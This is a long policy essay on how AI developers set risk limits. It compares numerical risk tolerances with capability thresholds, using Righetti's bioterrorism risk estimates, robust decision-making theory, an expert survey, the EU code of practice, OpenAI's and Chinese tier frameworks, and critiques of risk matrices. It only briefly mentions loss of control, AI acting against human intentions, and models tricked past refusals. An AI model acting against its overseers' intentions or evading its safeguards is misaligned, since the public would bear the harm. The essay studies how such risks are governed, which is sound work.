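*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk from lone attackers who try to start an epidemic if AI reaches a specific capability threshold for biology. The threshold is met when AI enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps to produce attack plans that an expert panel judges satisfactory.

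His model multiplies six quantities, from the number of people with the relevant training to the deaths an epidemic would cause. He based his estimates on past cases of bioterrorism, comparable rare events in other fields, and expert opinion. He concluded that crossing the threshold would raise the chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1% a year if no one took further precautions. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000 for the higher figure. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimate was a rise from 2,000 to 8,000.

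Righetti did not propose a risk tolerance, but his estimates can be used to work out what one would require. If a developer would accept 50 added deaths a year, and a model at his threshold would add 12,000, the model's safeguards could let through only about 0.4% of the misuse. With the reviewers' median, the limit would be about 0.8%. Safeguards that stopped nine attempts in ten would let through 10%, which is far too much on either estimate. A developer with this tolerance would therefore have to act well before a model reached Righetti's threshold, or keep such a model away from the general public.

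### Whether companies would estimate low

Koessler and colleagues raise four objections to their own proposal. The most serious, in their view, is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. They cite the lack of past incidents and a split in the relevant knowledge. Companies know what their models can do, which bears on u, while governments have intelligence about how many people want to carry out an attack, which bears on N.

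They also consider the objection that AI resembles electricity, a general technology whose supplier cannot foresee or control its countless uses. They reply that a regulator can specify which harms count, for example by including large single events that result directly from use of the model and leaving out job losses.

Their next objection is that a limit on risk gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. The developer with a tolerance of 50 might want to release a model with u = 2 and no extra safeguards. At two attempts a year, the model would add 200 expected deaths. If the developer's analysts assume one attempt every two years instead, the figure falls to 50 and the model is within the limit. Attacks of this kind are so rare that few outsiders could prove the assumption wrong. Koessler and colleagues warn that the calculation would then give the result "an added veneer of plausibility".

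They suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to involve outside assessors. A company could also have different people estimate different stages of an attack, so that no assessor could easily steer the total towards a particular result. Campos and colleagues propose that developers do most of this work before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure because no finished model is waiting for release.

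These measures would reduce the problem but not remove it, because a company still chooses the assessors, the scenarios and the method of combining the estimates, unless a regulator does. But capability thresholds are open to similar manipulation, since a developer can test a model half-heartedly or with a small computing budget. With a written estimate, a critic can at least see the assumption of one attempt every two years and ask for the evidence. Murray and colleagues add that numerical predictions can be publicly shown to be wrong. If a model of cyberattacks predicts ten times as much damage and no increase appears, its builders have reason to revise it. That check works for common harms such as fraud or ransomware, but years without a catastrophic biological attack would reveal little about whether the true rate was one in 50 years or one in 200.

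### Who chooses the tolerance

Someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable, which involves judgements such as how much to value a human life or the interests of future generations, and how cautious to be when estimates are uncertain. Koessler and colleagues and Campos and colleagues agree that regulators should ideally set the limit, because the public bears the risk and companies have an interest in a generous limit. Where no regulator does so, they would have companies set their own. Campos and colleagues ask those companies to consult the public and justify any large departure from other industries' norms.

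The total risk also depends on the number of developers. Campos and colleagues define a tolerance as the total risk society will accept from AI systems. If five developers each adopted a tolerance of 50 expected deaths a year and the risks added up, the public would face 250. Only a body with authority over all five could divide a total among them.

According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators elsewhere have mostly copied one another's limits, and few have systematically weighed costs against benefits. Many use the same limit for an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year. Limits for events that kill many people at once vary much more. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable chance ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country.

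A tolerance of 50 expected deaths a year looks strict by the standard for individual risk and lax by the standard for large accidents. Spread over eight billion people, it gives each person about a six in a billion chance of being killed each year, far below one in a million. But in the invented example it permits one attack that kills 10,000 people every 200 years. That is 5,000 times as often as the most generous limit allows for accidents that kill 1,000. The comparison is rough, because those limits usually cover a single site or activity, while AI services operate worldwide. Even so, a regulator that copied from other industries would first have to choose between the two kinds of limit.

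A single figure for expected deaths also does not reflect how people feel about very large disasters. By that measure, 10,000 deaths every 200 years and a million deaths every 20,000 years are equivalent. Dutch nuclear regulators instead require an accident that is ten times as deadly to be a hundred times less likely. If 10,000 deaths every 200 years were acceptable, a similar rule would allow an attack that kills a million people only once every two million years.

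Koessler and colleagues see the difficulty of these choices as a reason to start discussing them early, because companies already make them by default. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that capability thresholds avoid the question of how much risk to accept, but it does less to show that governments or companies could agree on an answer. Requiring agreement on a number first could also prevent parties with different risk tolerances from adopting a capability threshold that they would all accept.

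### Adoption by late 2026

Little of this had reached company policy by late 2026. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* reported in December 2025 that none of the twelve developers it covered had stated a tolerance that combined a probability with a severity, and none had documented a process for setting one. No developer had shown that its paired capability and safeguard levels kept the risk within a limit. SaferAI, which produced the assessment, based the grading criteria on its own proposal, so low scores partly reflect how far companies were from that approach.

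Some developers had adopted parts of it:

- OpenAI and xAI put numbers on severity. xAI's figure for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Neither company gives an acceptable probability.
- Meta lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent and describes scenarios that could lead to them. It has expressed a hope that research will make risks and benefits easier to quantify.
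- Google DeepMind pairs capability levels with levels of security against theft and explains the pairings, for which it received the highest score on that criterion, 50%.

xAI also has numerical limits for its safeguards and for the behaviour of its models. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy organisation that grades AI companies on safety, reports that xAI aims for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also wants them to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. The first limit resembles a control indicator, since it measures how much misuse gets through. Without a tolerance and a risk model, though, outsiders have no way to judge whether 1 in 20 is strict enough.

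In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues still described threshold definitions as largely qualitative or based on capability, and found no consensus on the best way to model AI risk.

Regulators have asked for parts of this approach without setting a limit on acceptable risk. The EU's code of practice calls for developers to model and estimate the most serious risks using "state of the art" methods, which it does not define. California's Senate Bill 53 concerns risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but that definition does not specify how likely such an event must be for the risk to be unacceptable.

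## The case for capability thresholds as robust rules when risk cannot be estimated

Deriving a capability threshold from a risk tolerance requires estimating the risk, and even advocates of this approach consider current estimates unreliable. People who defend capability thresholds as rules in their own right argue that when nobody can estimate a risk, a developer should choose a clear rule that would work acceptably under many different beliefs about it.

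### Uncertainty that nobody can measure

This argument draws on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), Knight used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, from calculation or past statistics, and "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to belong to any such group. A gambler can calculate the odds of a pair of dice, and a champagne maker can count how many bottles burst each year. Neither method can give the probability of a terrorist attack that relies on a new kind of AI model.

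Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of long-term policy, describe a broader condition called deep uncertainty. It arises when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of the following:

- the model of how causes lead to outcomes
- the probabilities to put into that model
- how to value the outcomes

Catastrophic misuse of AI arguably meets all three conditions. Analysts do not know whether a helpful model would mainly make attacks more likely to succeed or also lead more people to attempt them. The top of Righetti's range for yearly deaths was about 250 times the bottom. People also disagree about whether one huge attack is worse than many smaller ones that kill the same number of people in total.

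### Strategies that hold up across many futures

Lempert and colleagues suggest that policymakers stop trying to predict the future and look for actions that would turn out acceptably in most of the futures that could happen. A computer generates a large set of scenarios, from hundreds to millions, each of which combines one guess about how the world works with one strategy. The analyst then compares the strategies by their regret:

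regret = result of the best strategy for that future − result of the chosen strategy

A robust strategy has low regret across a wide range of futures, judged by the values of everyone involved. Analysts test one by searching for plausible futures in which it fails, and the case for it grows stronger if they find none. A strategy designed for a single best forecast may do very badly if the forecast is wrong. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) warns that relying on predictions can be dangerous when the world is changing fast.

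Robust strategies are often adaptive, meaning that they change in planned ways as new information arrives. In the RAND study's example, on global sustainable development, none of the fixed near-term strategies was robust. A capability threshold is adaptive because the developer decides in advance what to do when a specified ability appears. Until then, the developer releases models with ordinary safeguards and watches for the ability, without needing to forecast when it will appear.

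### When simple rules predict better

Psychologists have found that a simple rule can predict better than a complicated calculation, even when the effort of calculating doesn't matter. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) reviews 20 studies that compared ways of predicting which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two Chicago high schools has more dropouts. Multiple regression calculates how much weight to give each clue, tallying gives every clue the same weight, and take-the-best uses only the most reliable clue that distinguishes the two options. Regression fitted the known data best, but both simple methods predicted new cases better. Take-the-best used 2.4 clues on average, while the other two used 7.7.

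Gigerenzer and Brighton explain the result by splitting a method's prediction error into parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error a method makes on average because it is too simple to capture the real pattern. Variance is the error that comes from being too sensitive to the particular data available. A complicated method has little bias, but with few data it fits noise as well as the real pattern, so its variance is high. A simple rule has more bias but less variance, so its total error may be smaller when data are scarce.

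*Taking uncertainty seriously*, a Bank of England paper (Aikman, Galesic, Gigerenzer and colleagues, 2014), applied this idea to bank regulation. Rules that let banks use their own risk models had raised the number of calculations a large bank needed from single figures to hundreds of thousands or more. Yet simple indicators, such as a bank's leverage (how much it relies on borrowed money), often predicted bank failures in the global financial crisis better than complex measures. In simulations, simple methods were more likely to outperform complex ones when data were limited or when extreme losses were more common than a bell curve would suggest. A policy brief from SUERF (2023), a European forum for research on money and finance, describes the final version of Basel III, a later international accord on bank capital, as a shift back towards simplicity.

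Both of those conditions apply to estimates of catastrophic AI risk, which also multiply several uncertain quantities. If each of six inputs could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of 729 in the worst case. Even if the errors are independent and partly cancel, the typical error would be about fifteenfold.

But researchers in the bank study and the psychology experiments could compare predictions with what happened. The bank researchers knew which banks had failed, so they could discover that leverage was a good indicator of failure. There is no similar record of AI catastrophes, so nobody can check whether a given capability threshold separates dangerous models from safe ones. The evidence is therefore a good reason to distrust elaborate estimates, but a much weaker reason to trust any particular simple rule. Gigerenzer and Brighton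 write that all such rules "make bets" about their environment. In one of their artificial test environments, take-the-best did worse than a more complicated version of itself.

### The advantages of a rule about capability

The most important argument for capability thresholds in AI is that developers can test a capability before any harm occurs. A rule that waited for incident data would come too late, because good statistics on catastrophes would be available only after catastrophes had happened. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the harms covered by safety frameworks may be sudden or irreversible and usually come without adequate warning.

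Outsiders can also check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. A government institute with access to the model can run the same test as the developer and compare the results, though the developer controls that access unless the law requires otherwise. To check an estimate of the number of attacks each year, the institute would need intelligence about people's intentions, and even then it might not be able to tell whether the estimate was right.

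A capability threshold also gives a developer less room to choose convenient probabilities. Assuming fewer attackers lowers a risk estimate but doesn't change a test result, though the developer can still choose an easy test.

Finally, a developer can build caution into the rule by acting when it cannot rule out that a model has the capability. Suppose the threshold is a 5% success rate on a simulated attack, and a model fails all ten attempts. A model that truly succeeds 5% of the time would fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time:

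0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Ten failures are weak evidence that the model is below the threshold. By the usual statistical standard, the developer would need 59 failures in a row, because a model with a 5% success rate would fail 59 times in a row less than 5% of the time. If the rule required proof that the model had crossed the threshold, the developer could release it after ten failures. If the rule applied whenever the developer could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, the developer would have to add safeguards or keep testing.

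A developer that must act only on proof of danger benefits from weak tests. Requiring it to act unless it can show that the danger is absent changes its margin for error and also gives it a reason to build better tests. OpenAI acted on this principle when it tightened security around Astra before it was sure that the model had reached the Critical level.

A developer that acts early will sometimes pay for safeguards on a harmless model, and the safeguards may block legitimate work, such as vaccine research. The rule also stops distinguishing between models if the tests are so easy that every new model scores close to 100%, because the developer can then never rule the capability out.

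### Why aviation and nuclear power are imperfect models

The Frontier Model Forum agrees that a limit on risk is most directly connected to harm in society. It nevertheless prefers capability thresholds for now, calling them an "effective compromise" between risk and compute. It says that developers can use them to judge a system's safety even while risk estimates remain uncertain, and that limits on risk may become more useful if reliable estimation methods appear.

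The main obstacle, in its view, is that AI lacks the record of failures behind aviation's numerical limits. The Forum adds that risk estimates in established fields such as nuclear engineering often rely on components' past failure rates. An engineer can estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened by combining the failure rates of pumps and valves. Part of an AI risk model might work the same way, since researchers can test how often people complete one step of a task with a model's help. But the number of people who want to attack can't be measured the way a pump's failure rate can. Aviation safety also deals mostly with accidents, while AI safety frameworks focus more on deliberate misuse by people who can look for ways around the safeguards.

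At the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, AI companies, government officials and experts from both industries discussed the comparison. *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, a summary on the OECD's AI policy site that does not represent the organisation's official view, reports two reasons for caution. Frontier AI systems are new and constantly changing, with few past incidents to learn from, and they have so many uses that their risks are hard to estimate. Some participants objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it.

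That objection weakens any claim that a new technology can never have a risk limit. It is weaker evidence that AI companies could use one today, because nuclear engineers could test components long before a serious accident. The summary also suggests that the answer may depend on the danger. Cybercrime is an established problem with a record of losses, while AI systems acting against human intentions are a much newer concern. Deep uncertainty may therefore justify relying on capability thresholds alone for loss of control, but not for ordinary fraud or ransomware.

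Under the Forum's approach, once a model crosses a capability threshold, developers must still decide whether the safeguarded model is acceptable to release or train further. They consider the model's capabilities, how well they expect the safeguards to work, and how resilient society is, which are most of the inputs to a risk estimate. Developers can therefore use a capability threshold to decide when to begin this assessment without knowing the risk, but not to decide its outcome. The Forum also acknowledges that capability thresholds alone may not account for how people will use a system after its release. It is an industry body, and its member companies have an interest in keeping the kind of rule they already use.

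### What a survey of experts found

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of a wider group. The researchers, from GovAI, the OECD and Oxford, invited 379 experts in September and October 2024, and 166 took part. Most of those invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest were AI researchers from outside it. Of the respondents who described their work, between a fifth and just over a quarter came from each of academia, government, business and civil society.

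Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table below shows average support for each type of threshold and for the use of it that experts favoured most. A red line here is a capability that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

| Type of threshold | Support for having it | Best-supported use |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1.13 | Deciding when a model needs more safeguards (1.21) |
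| Risk | 1.07 | Informing the decision to release a model (1.22) |
| Red line | 1.01 | Deciding when to withdraw a released model (1.07) |
| Training compute | 0.28 | Identifying models that need closer examination (0.68) |

Experts wanted capability thresholds and risk tolerances about equally, but for different purposes. Their average response was neutral (0.00) to the statement that unreliable risk estimates are a reason to keep risk tolerances out of strict rules, such as a ban on releasing any model that exceeds a risk tolerance.

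The survey gives mixed support for the idea that capability is much easier to assess than risk. Experts agreed that the lack of reliable estimates makes risk tolerances hard to use (1.23), but they agreed almost as strongly that the limits of current tests cause problems for capability thresholds (1.21). They were more worried that companies would play down risks to stay within a tolerance (1.44). They also agreed that it was unclear which safeguards are adequate for which capabilities (1.13), and a capability threshold depends on knowing this as much as a risk tolerance does.

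Respondents in the private sector were roughly neutral about basing capability thresholds on risk tolerances (−0.08), while other respondents leaned in favour (0.70). Companies may know better how hard it is to derive the thresholds this way, or they may prefer not to have a limit on risk. We can't tell from the answers which explanation is right.

The results are limited because respondents came from a selected group and the researchers did not ask directly whether thresholds were a good idea at all. The researchers also defined a capability threshold as a capability paired with adequate safeguards, so support for it was partly support for a judgement about what "adequate" means. In a separate public consultation with 45 participants, one person objected to risk tolerances because "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability", which is close to the definition of deep uncertainty.

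### Telling a robust rule from a vague one

A robust capability threshold states when stronger safeguards must be in place, and the result is acceptable under most of the risk models that informed people take seriously. It must be specific enough that it could fail this test. Otherwise, defenders of thresholds could call almost any wording robust. A rule that calls for stronger safeguards when a model becomes "too dangerous" is compatible with every belief about risk, but only because nobody can tell when it applies.

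One way to test a threshold is to list plausible risk models and count how many would have the safeguards arrive in time. The formula for added expected deaths, N × p × (u − 1) × b × S, makes this possible. The list below combines invented values for the quantities that are hardest to know:

- attempts a year (N): 0.02, 0.2 or 2
- chance of success without the model (p): 0.1% or 1%
- deaths per successful attack (S): 10,000 or 1,000,000

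These give twelve risk models. Safeguards arrive in time if a model just below the threshold, released without extra safeguards (b = 1), adds no more deaths than some ceiling. People also disagree about the ceiling, so the table uses three ceilings.

| Threshold (uplift factor u) | Ceiling of 5 deaths a year | Ceiling of 50 | Ceiling of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 6 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
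| 2 | 3 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| 6 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

A threshold at a doubling of the chance of success is not robust on this list, since with a ceiling of 50 it comes too late in half of the cases. A threshold at 1.25 times does better, and its three failures all involve attacks that kill a million people, with at least one attempt every five years. A developer could set a separate, lower threshold for help with pathogens that could cause a pandemic and keep the higher one for other weapons.

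A lower threshold always passes more of these tests, so the developer must also count the cases in which safeguards come needlessly early. In the mildest of the twelve models, a threshold at 1.25 triggers safeguards when the added risk is only 0.05 deaths a year. Regret accounts for safeguards that come too early and too late, because it compares each threshold with the one that would have been best in that future.

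The list of models should be as varied as possible. Lempert and colleagues advise including some futures that may turn out to be implausible, because leaving out an important one does more damage than including an unnecessary one. All twelve models here assume that AI affects only the chance that an attempt succeeds. A better list would include some in which AI also increases the number of attempts, and some in which safeguards take so long to build that a developer must start work on them before its AI model reaches the threshold.

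### The beliefs that remain

One objection is that this test brings risk beliefs back in, because someone chose the twelve models and the ceilings are risk tolerances. A different list would favour a different threshold. If the list included a model with 200 attempts a year, even 1.25 might look reckless, and without the million-death attacks, 1.25 would pass every test at a ceiling of 50. Lempert and colleagues recognise this, writing that anyone who selects a strategy has implicitly treated the futures in which it fails as unimportant, and should know which ones they are. They also note that a related rule, which minimises the largest possible regret, can give too much weight to extreme but improbable events. To avoid that, an analyst has to decide which events are too improbable to matter.

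The "cannot rule out" principle involves a similar choice, because a developer that demands 59 failures instead of ten has decided how many false alarms it will accept to avoid missing a dangerous model. Knight also thought his distinction made no difference to how people act in an isolated case. Someone who faces an unmeasurable uncertainty still forms an opinion of the chances and acts on it.

Defenders can accept all of this and answer that a developer can justify a range much more easily than a single number. With a ceiling of 50 deaths and a threshold at 1.25, the safeguards arrive in time whenever N × p × S is 200 or less. The developer only needs to know that the true figure is not above 200, so two experts who estimate it at 2 and 200 can support the same rule.

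The robustness argument is a good answer to anyone who insists on a precise risk estimate before setting a threshold. But it doesn't justify keeping the developer's beliefs about risk private, because outsiders can judge whether a threshold is robust only if they know which risk models the developer considered and where the rule failed. A developer that relies on this argument therefore has a reason to publish those models and failures, even if it never publishes a probability.

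Probabilities may still be needed for the cases that remain. Lempert and colleagues say that they are more useful late in an analysis, when only a few important uncertainties are left. In the most dangerous of the twelve models, a system just below the 1.25 threshold would add 5,000 expected deaths a year. If the developer thinks that preventing 50 expected deaths justifies a lower threshold, that model needs only a 1% chance of being correct to justify one:

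0.01 × 5,000 = 50

Experts who cannot agree on the probability might still agree on whether it is above 1%. If they cannot agree on that either, the choice of threshold depends on whose judgement the developer trusts.

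## The case for tiers that combine capability, severity and likelihood

A developer can keep a testable threshold and also state how much harm it expects from a model that crosses it. The invented threshold was a doubling of a novice's chance of making a known weapon. With two attempts a year and a 1% chance of success without the model, a model at that threshold adds about 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a successful attack, which would kill about 10,000 people. If the developer included these estimates in its policy, the test would still determine which models need more safeguards, but readers could see why the developer chose that threshold and dispute its reasons.

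Policies of this kind usually have several risk tiers. Some designers define the tiers by what a model can do and add a risk estimate. Others start from expected harm and use capability only when they cannot estimate the harm.

### Starting from capability

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes the first approach. Since 2 August 2025, providers of the most powerful models have been legally required to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms. Signing the code is voluntary, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains, but it is the default way to show compliance. A signatory's tiers are now part of its case to the European Commission, which has had the power to fine these providers since 2 August 2026 under the AI Act's timetable.

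The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to set tiers for the main systemic risks. The tiers must be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities", and at least one must lie beyond what the model can already do. They "may additionally incorporate" risk estimates, so they need not include severity or likelihood. Elsewhere the code requires signatories to estimate both for every systemic risk, but in almost any format, including numerical ranges or labels such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high".

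The code then requires a signatory to justify how its tiers ensure that the risks are acceptable, both individually and together. The signatory must leave a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, the tests missed some of its abilities, or attackers get round the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory has to add safeguards and assess the model again before it proceeds. Its report to the EU's AI Office must include the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

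The code sets no figure for acceptable risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers choose the level themselves, but that fixing the criteria in advance keeps them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. This protection is limited, because signatories may update their frameworks. They must record how and why, which lets the AI Office see that a tier has moved.

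OpenAI (2026) released its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to explain how its practices fit the EU code and California's Senate Bill 53. The company kept its Preparedness Framework as the basis for those practices, some of which go beyond the law.

The newer document has three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control over AI. In cybersecurity, a Tier 1 model offers about as much help as public sources, or assists attacks that use known methods. A Tier 2 model gives small organisations substantial help, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal.

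OpenAI uses one severity floor to decide which dangers belong in the document, and it does not raise that floor from one tier to the next. The risks covered include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A Tier 3 model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new pathogen, yet the stated minimum harm is the same as for Tier 2. The Tier 2 description for biology is also nearly identical to the High threshold in the Preparedness Framework, where severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars. Nearly the same capability line therefore has two severity floors at least a hundredfold apart, so neither floor explains much about why OpenAI put the line there.

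OpenAI reports that it estimates both the probability and the severity of harm, and considers them when deciding whether to accept the residual risk. It publishes no figures for either estimate and no limit on the residual risk it will accept. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, such as election interference, because it expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand, and it calls its approach to this danger exploratory. The EU code lets signatories replace tiers with other criteria only for risks outside a specified list, and harmful manipulation is on that list.

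### Starting from expected harm

A group of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes defining each tier by the harm a system can be expected to cause, and attaching safeguards to the tier. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with four levels, from "acceptable" to "unacceptable". An 85% chance of fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, but both might be unacceptable if the chances rose to 95% and 5%. Under the proposal, a developer should not release a system if safeguards cannot reduce its risk to an acceptable level.

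Under this proposal, developers would use numbers wherever the evidence allows. Cybersecurity is its best candidate, partly because there is a record of past incidents. AI will also probably help attackers break into weak systems before strong ones, so smaller losses should provide data before larger ones occur. For risks with very uncertain estimates, such as loss of control, developers would instead describe scenarios, with the complete scenario as the top tier and partial versions as the lower ones. They would use capability tiers only for risks that they cannot describe through scenarios either. Most company frameworks, by contrast, start with capability tiers.

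A model's risk tier can change after release if tiers are defined by expected harm, even when the model itself hasn't changed. If a skilled new terrorist group appears, or someone publishes a reliable way to trick the model past its refusals, its capability tier stays the same but its expected harm rises. That could move it into a higher risk tier and oblige the developer to add safeguards. Someone has to keep watching for such changes, and Caputo and colleagues think governments are better placed than AI companies to assess malicious groups.

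The proposal includes safety buffers that push borderline systems into the higher tier, and these buffers grow with the measurement error and the severity of the tier. It offers two options for safeguards. A regulator could prescribe measures for each tier, such as protection against theft of a model's weights, or a developer could add measures of its own choice until the estimated risk falls far enough. A developer might, for example, pay $500,000 for a technique that makes the model 10% less likely to give harmful help (both figures are invented). The second option works only if someone can measure how much each safeguard reduces risk.

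Caputo and colleagues do not say where the boundaries between tiers should lie. They want governments and the public to decide how much risk is acceptable, and they put off comparing risks with benefits until researchers can measure the benefits better. They also do not apply the tiers to a real model, so it is unclear how often a developer would have to fall back from numbers to scenarios, and from scenarios to capabilities.

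### Tiers that depend on the model's surroundings

Some Chinese frameworks include likelihood indirectly, through the conditions in which people will use a model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) consider four factors: the deployment environment, who might cause harm, what the model enables, and how well society can withstand the damage. They wrote it for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the GLM models. The framework covers models whose weights anyone can download.

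The four factors correspond roughly to the terms in the formula for added expected deaths. The people who might cause harm determine the number of attempts (N), the model's abilities determine the uplift (u), and the way the developer releases the model affects how much misuse gets past the safeguards (b). Society's resilience affects both the chance of success (p) and the number of deaths (S). A model crosses the threshold when the first three factors together exceed what society can absorb, so the same model could be acceptable in one country or year and unacceptable in another.

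The result is a green, yellow or red zone. Developers can release the weights of a green model in full, must restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and must suspend the release of a red one. Z.AI staged the release of GLM-5.3, giving it to vetted security partners before publishing the weights. People can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, so Tse and colleagues also want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could turn it into. They want its capability thresholds set lower than those for a model that stays on the developer's servers.

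They describe placing the threshold as a holistic judgement and give no numbers or separate test for each factor. Two analysts who agreed about a model's abilities could put it in different zones, and an outsider could not tell which factor they disagreed about.

China's national standards body for cybersecurity, TC260, uses an ordered risk scale that leaves out likelihood. Version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework has five risk levels, from "low" to "extremely serious", based on the application scenario, the level of intelligence and the scale of use (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). Sector regulators are meant to adapt the scale to their own fields (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, a China-based international body, sorts responses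 by urgency and consequence. It recommends setting capability thresholds in advance for harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse, and prompt containment for faster and more frequent harms.

### How risk grids mislead

The most familiar way to combine severity and likelihood is a grid, or risk matrix. Each row is a range of likelihoods, each column is a range of severities, and each cell has a colour that determines the response. The EU code accepts risk estimates in this form, and Caputo and colleagues sketch a grid for their tiers. The grid below uses invented ranges, and each cell shows the range of expected deaths a year.

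| Chance per year | 100–1,000 deaths | 1,000–10,000 deaths | 10,000–100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10% | Yellow: 1 to 100 | Red: 10 to 1,000 | Red: 100 to 10,000 |
| 0.1–1% | Green: 0.1 to 10 | Yellow: 1 to 100 | Red: 10 to 1,000 |
| 0.01–0.1% | Green: 0.01 to 1 | Green: 0.1 to 10 | Yellow: 1 to 100 |

All three yellow cells cover the same range of expected deaths a year, but that range is very wide. A 0.11% chance of 1,100 deaths and a 9% chance of 900 deaths are both yellow, though the first has about 1.2 expected deaths a year and the second has 81.

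Cox (2008) calls this range compression in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* He found that typical grids can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Grids can also put hazards in the wrong order. A 0.9% chance of 900 deaths is rated green, even though its 8.1 expected deaths are more than the 1.2 expected from the yellow hazard.

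These errors can distort spending on safeguards. Suppose an attack would kill 5,000 people. One measure cuts its yearly chance from 0.9% to 0.11%, which prevents about 40 expected deaths a year but leaves the hazard rated yellow. Another cuts the chance from 1.1% to 0.9%, which prevents 10 expected deaths a year and moves the hazard from red to yellow. A developer that needs a yellow rating to release its model has a reason to pay for the second measure but little reason to pay for the first.

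A developer can also lower a hazard's colour rating by dividing it into smaller hazards. A 5% chance of an attack that kills 5,000 people is red. If analysts split it into ten equally likely attacks with different pathogens, each has a 0.5% chance and is yellow, although the total is still 250 expected deaths. The EU code's requirement to judge the overall risk would address this, but analysts would need the original numbers to combine the ten yellow ratings.

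More careful colouring cannot remove these errors completely. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post on Cox's proof, gives the geometrical reason. If risk is likelihood times severity, hazards of equal risk lie on a falling curve. Cell edges are horizontal and vertical, so no boundary between colours can follow that curve. Cox therefore required only that every red hazard be riskier than every green one, which means a red cell can never share an edge with a green one.

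With two further rules of this kind, only one three-colour pattern is possible on a three-by-three grid. The left column and the bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the rest are yellow. This pattern assumes that both scales start at zero, so the bottom row includes hazards that almost never happen. It would suit AI catastrophes badly, because anything in the lowest likelihood band would be green however many people it killed. The invented grid avoids this problem because its scales start above zero and each band is ten times the one before. An attack with a 0.001% chance a year of killing a million people would still fall outside the grid, even though that amounts to 10 expected deaths a year.

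Cox also warned that grids can be "worse than useless" when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare. This happens, for example, on a two-by-two grid whose scales run from 0 to 1 and divide at 0.5, if each hazard's likelihood and severity add up to 0.75. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 lands in a medium cell, but its risk (likelihood times severity) is 0.035. One with a likelihood of 0.35 and a severity of 0.4 lands in the low cell, but its risk is 0.14. Under these assumptions, every hazard rated medium has a lower risk than every hazard rated low. AI misuse fits the general pattern, with common scams and rare epidemics, though likelihood and severity are unlikely to be related this exactly.

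### Grids as a way to sort and discuss

Defenders of grids accept many of these faults but say that people use grids for other purposes. Talbot (2018), who writes on risk management, argues that a grid promotes discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating, and gives some consistency in setting priorities. He also reads Cox's article as a warning rather than a condemnation. Cox advised using grids with caution and explaining the judgements inside them. Krisper's *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) goes further than Cox, discussing 24 problems and recommending replacing grids entirely with fully quantitative methods.

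Evidence on how well grids communicate is mixed. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people. In the first, participants answered questions about flood risks using one of three grid designs or a short text, and the grids did not always lead to better understanding. In the UK government's risk register, which inspired the test material, each likelihood band is five times the one before, so the top two bands are much further apart than the bottom two. Labelling the bands 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, instead of 1 to 5, helped people understand this.

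Sorting makes sense when a team must choose which of fifty possible dangers to study first. A mistaken colour then wastes some time, and the discussion may correct it. Sorting is harder to justify when the colour determines whether a company releases a model, because small differences near a boundary decide the outcome and the company has an interest in the result.

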